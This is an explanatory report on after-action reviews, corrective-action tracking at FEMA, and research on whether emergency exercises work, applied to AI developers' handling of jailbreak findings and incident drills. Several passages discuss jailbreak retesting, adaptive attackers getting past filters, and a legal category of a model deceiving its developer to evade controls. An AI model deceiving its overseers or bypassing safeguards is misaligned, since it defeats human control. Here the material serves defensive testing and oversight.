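One way to protect candor is to hold organizations accountable for carrying out a review but not for what it finds. The US health department takes this approach with groups of healthcare providers. It suits AI developers less well, because customers and regulators need to know whether a released model is dangerous. *Learning About After Action Reporting from the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic* concludes that reports can serve both accountability and improvement, but that each purpose requires its own focus and methods. It suggests holding health departments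 accountable for analyzing root causes and making the resulting improvements.

An AI developer could write a detailed internal report and a shorter public one. Outsiders need the objectives, the model version, the testers' access and time, the results, the causes and the status of each repair. If they don't know how much access and time the testers had, for example, they can't tell whether a low attack success rate reflects strong safeguards or a weak test. They don't need the name of the engineer who missed an alert or the exact wording of a jailbreak.

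The company could still use security as an excuse to leave out embarrassing findings. An outside reviewer with access to both versions could state publicly whether the shorter one omits anything important. Governments may also withhold results, as the US government did with a report on a 2024 red teaming exercise.

Stoto and colleagues also propose a shared registry of reports in a common format, like the registries that have helped aviation. Entries would focus on lessons that apply elsewhere. An AI registry could include how two companies each failed to notice an open internet connection, without naming anyone or describing the attack that followed. But there are so few leading AI developers that readers could probably guess which company an anonymous entry described.

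## Improvement plans and the tracking of corrective actions

Central City now knows why its alert was late, but duty officers' accounts will keep locking until someone changes the monthly test. An improvement plan assigns that change to a named person and sets a deadline. In American practice, the plan is a table with one row for each corrective action, often attached to the after-action report.

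### What an entry contains

*After-Action Report/Improvement Plan (AAR/IP)*, a template from Missouri's emergency management agency, includes a blank plan with eight columns. The table below shows these columns as rows, filled in for two invented cases, the late alert and the AI developer whose engineer spent 35 minutes getting approval to switch off a leaking feature.

| Column | Central City | AI developer |
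|---|---|---|
| Capability | Public warning | Control over released models |
| Issue | A locked account delayed the alert by 11 minutes | Approval took 35 minutes because the duty manager didn't answer |
| Corrective action | Have every duty officer send a monthly test alert from their own account | Change the plan so that the engineer calls the deputy after ten minutes |
| Capability element | Exercise | Planning |
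| Responsible organization | Emergency management office | Security department |
| Contact | Supervisor of the alert system | Head of incident response |
| Start date | June 1 | June 1 |
| Completion date | July 15 | June 12 |

The capability element records what kind of thing has to change. *After-Action Report*, a similar template from Bismarck, North Dakota, allows five elements: planning, organization, equipment, training and exercise. If nearly every row is marked "training", the organization may be blaming its staff for faults in its plans or equipment.

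The Missouri template also includes an instruction to keep recommendations out of the issue column. For example, "Officers need more training on the alert system" is a recommendation that can be mistaken for an issue, and it would have been the wrong recommendation for Central City.

The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* applies the SMART test to corrective actions as well as objectives. In its example, Central City will hold a seminar to clear up confusion among the organizations that respond to chemical spills. The city must finish planning the seminar within 90 days and identify everyone it needs to invite within 105 days.

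This entry is a poor model because the city could meet both deadlines without ever holding the seminar, and nothing in the entry would show whether the confusion had ended. A better version would give dates for the seminar and for a later drill in which each organization has to state its role correctly.

### Tracking an action until it is closed

Under HSEEP, organizations should track every corrective action and keep reporting on it until it is complete. FEMA's online course *IS-45 Continuous Improvement Overview* recommends putting one manager or group in charge of tracking. That manager or group regularly asks the owner of each action about progress, shortages of money or staff, and anything else that might delay the work. Ideally, the owner completes the action before the next disaster.

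The course lists five ways to measure progress. Suppose Central City has 12 duty officers. It could count how many have sent a test alert, tick off stages such as rewriting the procedure, record only the start and finish of the work, track its cost, or measure how quickly officers can now send an alert. Only the last shows whether residents would get a faster warning. The others show that work is being done, which is still useful to know if it takes a year.

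### Why a later exercise should test the repair

HSEEP also calls for organizations to validate completed actions and decide which need another exercise. A city can count the spare radios it has bought, but it can check a new rule about whom to call only by having staff use it.

The AI developer's fix, for example, could move the problem elsewhere, since the company now depends on the deputy answering when the engineer calls after ten minutes. A drill in which both the manager and the deputy are unreachable would test this. Rereading the plan probably wouldn't reveal the weakness, because whoever wrote the new rule is likely to assume that someone will answer.

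FEMA's *Continuous Improvement* page describes four phases. Staff collect information, analyze it, carry out the fixes and finally measure whether the completed actions had any effect.

### What auditors found at FEMA

FEMA maintains this doctrine and also has to follow it. Every two years it runs a national-level exercise with thousands of participants from government and industry. Auditors have repeatedly examined what happens to the corrective actions from these exercises and from real disasters.

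*FEMA's Management of Corrective Actions and Lessons Learned from National-Level Exercises* (2012), by the Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, examines the corrective actions assigned to FEMA after the 2007 and 2009 exercises. FEMA had completed fewer than 40% of them, according to the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2012). FEMA also hadn't checked that the completed actions would improve its future performance.

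FEMA already had a web-based tool, the Corrective Action Program System, which *CAP System Frequently Asked Questions* describes as a way for federal, state and local officials to prioritize, track and analyze corrective actions. The Inspector General recommended clearer rules, regular meetings of the committee in charge, and validation of every completed action through an exercise or a real event. FEMA agreed to all three recommendations.

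Two years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked beyond FEMA. Its report *Emergency Preparedness* (2014) covered five departments and three events: a 2010 exercise on a nuclear attack, a 2011 exercise on a major earthquake, and Hurricane Sandy in October 2012. The table shows how many corrective actions each department had closed by November 2014.

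| Department | 2010 exercise | 2011 exercise | Hurricane Sandy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 2 of 4 | 27 of 29 | 8 of 10 |
| Energy | None assigned | 8 of 8 | 7 of 9 |
| Health and Human Services | 3 of 3 | 22 of 22 | 22 of 44 |
| Homeland Security | 90 of 94 | 14 of 14 | 5 of 14 (FEMA only) |
| Justice | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 21 of 25 |
| Total | 98 of 104 | 73 of 75 | 63 of 102 |

The departments had closed 94% of the actions from the first exercise and 97% from the second, but only 62% from the hurricane. The exercises were older, which probably explains part of the gap. Actions from a real disaster may also be harder to complete, but the figures can't separate the two explanations.

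They also can't show that the repairs worked. An action counted as closed when the department responsible reported it closed. For example, the nuclear exercise revealed uncertainty about who would command National Guard troops. The Defense Department held working sessions for two years and issued a formal instruction in July 2013. The instruction changed policy, but only another exercise or an actual attack would show whether commanders can apply it under pressure.

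GAO's main criticism was that FEMA could not have assembled this table. Under a 2012 FEMA plan, departments were to track all federal actions from national exercises in the Corrective Action Program System. Outside Homeland Security, only the health department had updated its entries, and only for the 2010 exercise. The other departments preferred their own methods, and FEMA had no power to make them use the system. For FEMA's annual report on national preparedness, they provided anecdotes about what they had achieved.

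The Energy Department had no data system for tracking corrective actions. Senior staff monitored them informally, and the department still closed all eight from the 2011 exercise. A good manager can track so few actions without a database. The lack of a shared record matters more to outsiders, who can't tell which national weaknesses remain.

By 2020, FEMA was falling short at an earlier step, reviewing its own response to disasters. Its policy was to do this for every major disaster that the president declared. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020) found that FEMA had completed 29% of the reviews for disasters from January 2017 to early January 2020. Another 43% were pending or under way. FEMA had not completed the remaining 27%, or didn't know their status.

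The agency had set no deadlines for its own reviews, although it gave states 90 days to report on exercises it funded and gave search and rescue teams 30 days to report after returning from a deployment. Each regional office had only one or two people to write the reviews, and new disasters kept taking them away from the work.

FEMA's regional offices tracked their own corrective actions and passed the ones they couldn't resolve to headquarters. Headquarters staff tracked these in a series of Excel files, which FEMA considered a poor long-term solution. The agency had adopted the Defense Department's lessons-learned database after a GAO recommendation in 2016, but by July 2019 it had stopped using it for this purpose, saying it wasn't user-friendly. Regional staff generally couldn't see what headquarters was doing about the problems they had passed on.

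Completed reviews could still be useful. FEMA's report on the 2017 hurricanes led one region to update its plans for Puerto Rico. New York City officials read the same report and worked on how to house people if federal help came late. The report was the only disaster review from the period that GAO could find on FEMA's website.

### The systems FEMA built in response

FEMA issued new guidance in January 2022 on which disasters to review first, how long a review should take and when to share it. In June 2022 it launched the Issue Resolution System, a database for problems found in reviews of major disasters, and planned to add records going back to 2017. GAO then closed its recommendations as implemented. It wrote that the database should let staff track problems and evaluate improvement "if fully utilized". That condition is sensible because FEMA had already abandoned one database.

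GAO had confirmed that the guidance and the system existed, which is weaker evidence than a count of completed corrective actions. In November 2023, FEMA still described tracking as "a challenging task in emergency management" when it announced its *CITAP Improvement Series Webinar* (2023).

In the latest assessment, *National Level Exercises* (2026, updated in July), the Congressional Research Service warns that the benefits of national exercises may be lost without greater accountability for recording and acting on the results. The public can't check whether the results are recorded and acted on, because FEMA doesn't publish reports on these exercises. The energy and health departments also run large exercises, and nobody is required to combine their findings with FEMA's.

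GAO's 2020 findings concerned reviews of real disasters, and FEMA's Issue Resolution System is the official record for those reviews. Neither GAO nor the Congressional Research Service establishes that a corrective action from a national exercise would be entered in that system. The briefing nonetheless treats FEMA's new systems as an answer to the problem of tracking exercise results.

The current national exercise, which began in April 2026 and will end in 2027, could settle this. In its scenario, terrorists use cyberattacks to damage critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could evaluate the findings, track corrective actions and fund improvements. A count of the corrective actions that a later exercise has validated would be particularly useful, because none of these audits includes one.

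### Tracking flaws in AI systems

An AI red team's flaw report, which includes the model's output and a severity rating, contains roughly the first half of an improvement plan entry. To track the repair, the developer also needs to record an owner, a deadline, the affected model versions and the result of a retest.

The severity rating usually determines how soon the repair is due. In conventional computer security, a common scoring system rates flaws from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how difficult the attack is and what it exposes. Some organizations tie deadlines to these scores. In 2019, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to repair critical flaws in internet-connected systems within 15 days of detection, and flaws one level below critical within 30 days.

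Jailbreaks are harder to score because one might work on a single question in one attempt out of 50, while another might unlock nearly every forbidden task. A useful rating would cover how dangerous the help is, how many tasks the jailbreak unlocks, how often it works and how much skill it takes. The developer should record these separately, because a repair may improve only one of them. For example, a new filter might cut the success rate from 40% to 2%, but the answers that still get through could be just as dangerous as before.

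A problem may also need more than one deadline. When a filter fails in a rare language, as in the previous section's example, the developer could block the affected topic in that language within hours, but might need weeks to collect examples and retrain the filter. The plan should have separate rows for the block and the retraining, each with its own date. Otherwise, someone may close the entry after the temporary fix and leave the topic blocked indefinitely for users of that language.

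The organizational cause in that example was an earlier report that went to the wrong group, so the improvement plan needs a third row for changing where reports go. Managers could test the change by submitting a dummy report and checking whether it reaches the right engineer.

An improvement plan can't fully fix an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The developer can release a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Testing has to find the serious flaws before release, because later fixes may not reach the copies that matter.

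### What frameworks and laws require after a finding

Developers' published safety frameworks often restrict a model's release after serious findings. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI committed not to deploy a model with dangerous capabilities above a set level until its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. This gives staff a strong reason to finish a repair, because the launch depends on it. Once the model is public, the company can no longer delay the launch, so it needs deadlines for repairs. Someone tracking Anthropic's promise of quick updates after a broad jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, for instance, would need to define "quick" as a number of hours.

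The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. They must also track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures. A serious incident involves actual harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so a flaw that a red team finds in a closed test wouldn't normally count. The developer still has to reduce the risk, but the Act sets no specific deadline for doing so.

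California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they use the results of their risk assessments to decide on safeguards. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incidents pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

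That exclusion is reasonable, because developers might avoid difficult tests if every alarming result went to the state. But it may also keep the most important red teaming results out of any public record of repairs. SB 53 allows fines for developers that don't follow their own frameworks, so a repair deadline in a framework could be enforceable. This gives companies a reason to leave it out.

### What a clean retest can show

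After a repair, testers usually start by rerunning the attack that worked before, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra against old jailbreaks. If the attack fails every time, they can calculate how high its true success rate might still be.

Let p be the chance that any one attempt gets through, and n the number of independent attempts. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

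> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

> p ≈ 3/n

| Attempts, all clean | 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A few successful drills are weak evidence that an incident team is reliable. As the first row shows, staff who respond correctly three times in a row might still fail in more than half of such emergencies.

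A short retest can show that a repair made some difference. If a jailbreak used to work 40% of the time, ten failures in a row would be very unlikely without a real change (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%). It takes many more attempts to show that the remaining success rate is low. A single success in 300 attempts raises the 95% upper confidence bound on that rate from about 1% to about 1.6%.

Even a 1% rate may be too high. Someone who makes 300 attempts at that rate has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and a patient attacker can make that many in an afternoon. The developer needs to base n on the number of attempts it expects attackers to make before it notices and blocks them.

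The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and come from the same mix of attacks that the developer wants to know about. Testers can easily break this assumption by writing ten attacks and running each 30 times, which gives them 300 attempts but only ten ideas. If all ten ideas fail, as many as 26% of similar ideas could still work. If engineers used the same prompts to build the repair, a clean result may show only that the filter blocks those prompts, so the retest should include prompts the engineers haven't seen.

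An adaptive attacker deliberately violates the assumption by learning from each refusal, so the bound doesn't apply, no matter how large n is. In the Claude Fable 5 tests, nobody could have used the public contest's low success rate to predict how quickly government testers, working under different conditions, would get answers.

After a repaired system withstands the original attack, developers should have skilled people who know what the repair changed try a new attack, and should report how much time and access those people had. One firm needed five days to adapt its jailbreak to Fable 5's launch filters, so a retest that stopped after two days would have missed it.

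Testers should also try ordinary requests. A filter that refuses every question about chemistry would block every test attack on that subject, and the entry in the improvement plan would look complete until teachers and pharmacists complained that the filter also refused their ordinary questions.

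## What research shows about whether exercises work

Finding out whether an exercise has made an organization better at handling emergencies is much harder than retesting a repaired filter, because the staff may never face the emergency they rehearsed. Most research on this question comes from health care and public health.

### Four levels of outcome

The Kirkpatrick model, which educators use to evaluate training, separates four outcomes: participants' reactions, what they learn, how their behavior changes, and the results for the organization. In *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) applied it to two exercises held shortly before a terrorist bombing. The examples in this table use the invented AI developer whose staff practice switching off a leaking feature.

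| Level | Example at an AI developer | Evidence from emergency exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Staff say the drill was useful | Plentiful and mostly positive |
| Learning | The engineer on call can name the deputy who may approve a shutdown | A fair amount, mostly from tests soon after training |
| Behavior | The engineer calls the deputy after ten minutes without an answer from the manager | Little, mostly from simulations and interviews |
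| Results | Fewer customers' files leak in the next real incident | Very little, and hardly any with a comparison group |

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. The engineer might enjoy the drill and learn the deputy's name but still hesitate to wake a senior colleague at night. Even calling right away won't help customers much if a cloud company then takes three hours to act.

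### Reactions and short-term learning

*What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017), the broadest review, covered 86 studies, 65 of them American. Immediately after an exercise, participants generally knew more about emergency procedures and felt more competent and confident. The most common benefit for organizations was finding gaps in their plans. Only a few studies looked at later effects on people's work or on a real response, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether the gains lasted.

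Later reviews found similar gaps. Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, selected 29 papers, many of which evaluated exercises with questionnaires or debriefings. They call exercises an excellent tool for improving disaster response, but also ask for more rigorous evaluation. A questionnaire can't show that a response improved, so the need for better evaluation is better supported than the claim that exercises are an excellent tool. Pek, Quah and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters*, found only 20 eligible studies of full-scale exercises from 2001 through 2021.

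Organizers can easily collect participants' reactions by handing out a form before people leave. For example, *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports on tabletop exercises in four countries. In the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85% of participants agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. But they had just spent their time on the exercise and hadn't yet had to use anything they learned.

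Participants can be more critical when a form asks about something specific. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* (Dausey and Moore, 2014) describes 12 tabletop exercises on pandemic influenza in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, with 558 participants from 14 countries. In the six exercises that used rating scales, 82% to 100% of participants planned to use what they had learned. In the five where the form asked whether the exercise had identified important gaps in preparedness, only 50% to 77% agreed.

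Dausey and Moore suggest that the ratings were lower because tabletop exercises don't test operations directly and leave little time for each topic, and because some participants may have been reluctant to point out their government's weaknesses. The lower ratings are a poor result for organizers whose main purpose is to find gaps, even if participants enjoyed the exercise.

### Confidence without knowledge

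Controlled studies can show whether people have learned something from training. *Preparing medical first responders for crises* (Baetzner, Wespi and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 55 studies of disaster training that either had a comparison group or tested the same people before and after. The training ranged from lectures to simulated disasters. Of these studies, 35 followed a single group, six had a comparison group without random assignment, and 14 were randomized trials.

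Most of the studies reported some improvement, but several show why self-reports can mislead. In one, 26 trainee emergency medical technicians practiced responding to a collapsed building. Afterwards they reported more knowledge and confidence, but their scores on a knowledge test didn't improve. In another, 22 physicians became more confident after lectures and discussions, but their test scores didn't improve either. A third study found the same pattern among 76 volunteers who learned psychological first aid.

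These three studies were small, and a knowledge test can miss practical skills. Even so, they suggest that asking staff how ready they feel is an unreliable way to judge a drill. Overconfident staff could be worse off than before the drill if they stop checking the written plan.

The randomized trials also provide less evidence about exercises than their number suggests. Only five of the 14 had a group that received no training. The other nine compared one kind of training with another, so they can show which works better but not how much either improves on no training. In one of the five, researchers gave some of 292 paramedics a lecture, some a written memory aid, and some both. All three groups sorted patients on paper more accurately than those who received neither, but the two groups with the memory aid did best. An AI developer might likewise gain more from a card listing who can approve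 a shutdown than from another presentation about the plan.

Trials that compare methods can still help organizers with small budgets. In one trial, 29 paramedic students sorted casualties with about the same accuracy in virtual reality as in a live simulation. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025) reviewed simpler simulations for hospitals in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* and concluded that they can provide many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises at much lower cost.

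### Behavior in simulations

In the review by Baetzner and colleagues, fewer than a third of the studies measured how people performed, and only one measured how a whole team performed. In that study of 63 emergency medical technicians, teams that had taken a one-day course did no better in a simulated disaster than teams that hadn't. The study was small and lacked random assignment, so it doesn't prove that team training fails. But the review contained no controlled evidence that training improved teamwork, which is the aim of most emergency exercises.

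A training program at a hospital in Eilat, Israel, provides more encouraging evidence from outside observers. *Improving Mass Casualty Event Response* (Katz-Dana, Shiri and colleagues, 2025) describes the program, which took place during the war that began in October 2023. The hospital had 65 beds, and displaced civilians had suddenly doubled the city's population. Health ministry evaluators first ran a mass casualty drill and reported many problems. For example, team leaders didn't communicate with the person in charge, nobody had forms for ordering blood, and staff never opened the area for patients awaiting surgery or transfer.

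Eighty doctors and nurses then practiced trauma skills, took part in six medium-sized simulations and finished with a hospital-wide exercise involving 45 simulated patients. The organizers revised the hospital's emergency procedures between the last two stages. When the ministry ran a second drill about a week later, staff communicated well, ordered blood correctly and used the holding area.

This design is stronger than a questionnaire because people outside the training team watched what staff did. But there was no comparison hospital, and staff could have improved partly because they had already done the ministry's drill once. The evaluators also gave no scores, and nobody tested the staff again months later. An AI developer could use the same design by having an outside evaluator run similar drills before and after a training program. A third drill six months later would show how much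 of the improvement had lasted.

### Measuring cybersecurity exercises automatically

Software can record behavior in much more detail than an evaluator with a notebook. Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, studied the emails and activity logs of 76 learners in 23 teams across five tabletop exercises on the INJECT platform described earlier. Each team had up to 18 key tasks to complete.

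The researchers sorted the emails by the kind of thinking they involved, from recalling a fact to producing something new, and compared this with the kind of thinking each task required. A score of 0 meant a match, 1 meant a neighboring level and 2 meant a larger mismatch. Each extra point multiplied the odds of completing the task by 0.65. If a team had a 50% chance of success with a score of 0, its chance would be about 39% with a score of 1 and about 30% with a score of 2.

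The mismatch explained little of the overall difference in performance. A weakness of the score is that it partly measures whether a team wrote anything, because a team that sent no email about a task automatically received a 2.

A second analysis used a model to predict which tasks teams would complete, based on the text of the emails and the activity logs. Given one completed and one failed task, the model would rank the completed one higher about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Instructors might use such a model to notice a struggling team early.

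Borchers and colleagues predicted success within an exercise, not in a real incident, and most of the participants were students. Their main contribution on whether exercises work is an easy way to measure behavior. An AI developer could record the same actions in drills and real incidents to check whether teams that do well in one also do well in the other.

### The Manchester Arena bombing

On May 22, 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester, England, and 116 others needed hospital treatment. By coincidence, the region's health services had held two mass-casualty exercises two months earlier. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop exercise for 108 people, mostly commanders. In Exercise Socrates, hospitals and ambulance crews responded in real time to a simulated attack with 187 casualties at Manchester's airport.

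Skryabina and colleagues surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain that year, 79 of them in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise felt better prepared by their training than the 50 who hadn't. With 18 comparisons between the groups, about one would look significant by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large (p = 0.001).

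The other 17 comparisons showed no clear difference. The two groups rated their own performance almost equally and were about equally likely to say their role had been clear.

Participants were more positive when the researchers asked directly about the exercises. Of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with five of the 13 who had attended Elsa. Some people attended both, so the comparison is imperfect, but the results suggest that hospital staff got more from carrying out the response than from discussing it.

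Interviews with 21 of the Manchester responders revealed more specific effects. Both exercises had tested an unfinished plan that told each hospital in advance how many casualties to expect. On the night of the bombing, officials decided to use it, and ambulance controllers didn't have to phone hospitals to find beds. One interviewee said that officials wouldn't have made this decision without the results of Socrates. Another had learned in the exercise to keep operating rooms free for head injuries and believed that this saved lives.

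These accounts describe changes in behavior and possibly in results, which hardly any other study has captured. But both the survey and the interviews relied on what people said about themselves, and the people who answered may have differed from those who didn't. Skryabina and colleagues therefore overstate their findings when they call them "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. An independent measure, such as the time from injury to surgery, would have been more convincing.

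The lack of a difference in self-rated performance doesn't show that the exercises failed either. Everyone worked under the same plan that night, and people who had missed the exercises said they relied on colleagues who had attended. If an exercise improves a whole hospital, comparing two groups of its staff will hide much of the effect. A better study would compare hospitals that held exercises with similar hospitals that didn't.

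Timing probably helped too. Several interviewees said the exercise was still fresh in their minds, and one wondered whether it would have worked as well after six months. England's health service requires hospitals to hold a major live exercise only every three years, and the Manchester study can't show how much staff would remember after that long.

### The 2009 influenza pandemic

The exercises that Dausey and Moore describe also came shortly before a real emergency, the H1N1 influenza pandemic that began in 2009. They ran from August 2006 to December 2008. Countries that had taken part in joint regional exercises later reported that the exercises had improved their response. Dausey and Moore mention this in one sentence, citing other publications, and give no measurements.

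The countries' own view is useful, since they knew what they had done differently. But the organizers had chosen them because they already belonged to regional networks for tracking disease, so they might have shared information quickly in 2009 even without the exercises. To separate the effect of the exercises from that of the networks, researchers would need to compare these countries with network members that held no exercises.

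In January 2013, the researchers interviewed health officials who had helped plan the exercises. Most of their countries had reused at least some of the materials, and one country with no previous experience had since organized many local exercises of its own. This is a lasting change in behavior, but it doesn't show whether the exercises led to better responses.

### The World Health Organization's records

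WHO has one of the largest collections of exercise reports. *Simulation exercises and after action reviews* (Copper, Mayigane and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the activities WHO supported from 2016 to 2019, including 117 exercises and 63 reviews of real emergencies. Reports were available for only 56 of the exercises and 42 of the reviews. If countries were more willing to submit reports on exercises that went well, the collection would give too favorable a picture.

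Of the 56 exercises, 46 concerned epidemics or pandemics and only one tested the response to a radiation emergency. Many more exercises included a tabletop discussion (36) than had participants act out a response (10 functional and 10 full-scale).

Exercises and real emergencies exposed some of the same weaknesses, such as the lack of a unified command and poor involvement of relevant organizations. This suggests that exercises reveal real problems, but the evidence is modest because nearly any response could have problems with coordination. It would be stronger if a country had found a specific fault in an exercise and then encountered the same fault in an emergency.

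Copper and colleagues had no outside data to judge whether the exercises had any effect. They suggest that future studies compare exercise results with measures such as deaths, illness and the speed of outbreak response.

### How to design a better exercise

Researchers may be able to say which exercise designs work better, even if they can't say how much exercises help. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence comparing designs in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* and found 15 relevant studies. Ten of them evaluated a single exercise. Only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria.

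The review's main advice is to choose one primary aim early and let it determine the type of exercise, the scenario, the questions, the facilitator's role and the evaluation. Most of the exercises it covers had several aims.

An exercise's aims can conflict. Suppose an AI developer wants one drill to train new engineers and measure how fast the incident team is. A facilitator who explains each step will help the new engineers learn but will spoil the measurement. If the facilitator says nothing, the time will be accurate, but the engineers may get lost and learn little. Two shorter drills, one for each aim, would probably serve the company better.

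An exercise with one primary aim can still have several objectives. The company could assess the incident team against separate objectives for confirming a report, getting approval and switching off the feature. Copper and colleagues also recommend limiting an exercise to a few concrete objectives.

Chambers and colleagues give other practical advice:

- **Content.** Start with problems that past exercises revealed and choose the scenario afterwards, as in HSEEP.
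- **Questions.** Ask for a specific decision at a specific moment, such as whether to close schools now.
- **Seating.** Consider putting people of similar rank together in small groups, because some are afraid to make mistakes in front of their superiors. Mixed groups are better when a question needs several kinds of expertise.
- **Debriefing.** Follow the hotwash with a second discussion a few weeks later, when people have had time to reflect.

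This advice is sensible, but little evidence supports it. In nine of the 15 studies, the lessons came at least partly from the authors' own reflections, and many of those authors had designed the exercise. Chambers and colleagues cite one study for the warning that several aims may conflict, in which developers tried out a set of exercise cards with three groups. None of the 15 studies randomly assigned groups to exercises with either one aim or several.

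The reviews also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Eight of the 15 studies came from the 2017 review of 86 studies. Another of the 15 is a 2018 review, also led by Skryabina, of how 64 studies evaluated health exercises. It recommends using the Kirkpatrick levels to write surveys to give before and after an exercise.

In 2019, So and colleagues evaluated an online tabletop exercise about children's needs in a smallpox outbreak. They surveyed participants before and after the exercise, followed up at one and six months, and had independent evaluators observe it. The study was one of only two to give adequate information on every quality criterion. Chambers and colleagues used it only for lessons about design, so they don't report whether the gains lasted.

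### Why rare emergencies are hard to study

Researchers need enough real emergencies to compare, as well as better surveys. Suppose that cities without exercises respond well to half of their major emergencies, and that exercises would raise this to 70%, a large improvement. A study would need about 93 emergencies in each group, or 186 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If each city has one major emergency every ten years, researchers would have to follow 186 cities for a decade.

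The emergencies would also differ, so a city that handles a small flood well hasn't necessarily outperformed one that struggles with a large earthquake. Cities that choose to hold exercises may also have more money and better managers, and might have responded better anyway. Researchers could address this by assigning exercises at random, but few governments would agree to leave half their cities without exercises for ten years.

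For these reasons, many researchers measure preparedness instead of results. *Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness*, for example, found that scores for training and drills were strongly related to total preparedness scores. This shows that organizations that do well on one part of an assessment tend to do well on the whole, but not that they respond better to a disaster.

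### Whether AI incidents could make measurement easier

AI developers may have an advantage in testing whether exercises work, because minor incidents such as a newly reported jailbreak could be far more common than floods or bombings. A company that handled ten incidents a week would reach 186 in about 19 weeks. Its systems would already record when each report arrived, when someone confirmed it and when a fix reached users. The company could randomly choose which incident teams take part in a drill first and compare their response times with those of teams that haven't yet had the drill.

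However, incidents handled by the same team aren't independent, because a good team tends to do well every time. The usual correction multiplies the required number of incidents by:

> 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of incidents per team, and r is the share of the variation that comes from differences between teams. Borchers and colleagues found an r of 0.20 among their cybersecurity learners. If each team handled ten incidents, the multiplier would be 1 + 9 × 0.20 = 2.8, and the study would need about 520 incidents from 52 teams.

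Few developers are likely to have 52 incident teams. A company with four couldn't make up for this by waiting for more incidents, because at that value of r even thousands would give only about as much information as 20 independent ones. It could instead compare each team with its own earlier record and start the teams' drills in different months, in random order. Teams that hadn't yet had their drill would show whether something else, such as a new filter, had made everyone faster. Developers could also pool their results if they agreed on what counts as an incident and when to start timing the response.

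Two problems would remain even then. Teams still waiting may learn the lessons early from other teams, as some staff did in Manchester. Drills may also make people more alert and more likely to report problems they would once have ignored. Recorded incidents would then rise while the company was getting better at handling them, so response times for comparable incidents would be a fairer measure than a count.

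Minor incidents also test only the tasks they share with a crisis. Frequent jailbreak reports could show whether drills help engineers reach a manager and change a filter quickly. They would reveal much less about how executives would handle the theft of a model or a government demand to shut one down, because those situations would rarely come up.

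## Why lessons from exercises are recorded and then not acted on

The benefit of exercises that researchers report most often is that organizations find gaps in their plans. Finding gaps helps only if someone closes them before an emergency. After several disasters, investigators have found that officials had learned of a serious weakness from an earlier exercise and hadn't fixed it.

### Lessons that keep coming back

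In *Lessons We Don't Learn*, Donahue and Tuohy (2006) investigated why American emergency services repeat their mistakes. They read government reports on major incidents from the previous two decades, then spent a day with 11 senior incident managers from large US cities. Between them, the managers had dealt with the Oklahoma City bombing, the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina.

When the researchers asked which problems came up on every incident, several managers immediately named unclear and competing command structures, and the rest agreed. Investigators had criticized command after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the September 11 attacks in 2001 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The other recurring problems were communications, planning, the supply of people and equipment, and public information.

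The managers attributed much of the communications trouble to people. Agencies spent millions on hardware but wouldn't agree on a shared system or use it with discipline. A city could therefore buy new radios, mark the corrective action complete, and still have the same problem in the next disaster.

The same category of problem recurring across reports doesn't necessarily show a failure to learn, because a category as broad as communications will appear in almost any report on a large emergency, sometimes as a success. Donahue and Tuohy acknowledge that responders notice problems where they put in the most effort. They also left exercise reports out of their review and didn't formally code the documents. Their study is more useful for the managers' explanations of why changes don't last.

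In this account, an organization learns by identifying a lesson, finding its cause, devising a new procedure, practicing it and making it routine. The managers saw weaknesses at every step and thought practice in particular got too little time. Staff who have barely rehearsed a new procedure go back to the old one under stress. A chief from Oklahoma City recalled that after the bombing his colleagues thought they were ready for the next major incident, but then had the same problems again.

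Many lessons are never put into practice. By the time a report comes out, politicians have often turned to other issues and the money has gone elsewhere. Agencies leave details out of these reports because they fear blame, and chiefs in other cities find it hard to imagine the same thing happening to them.

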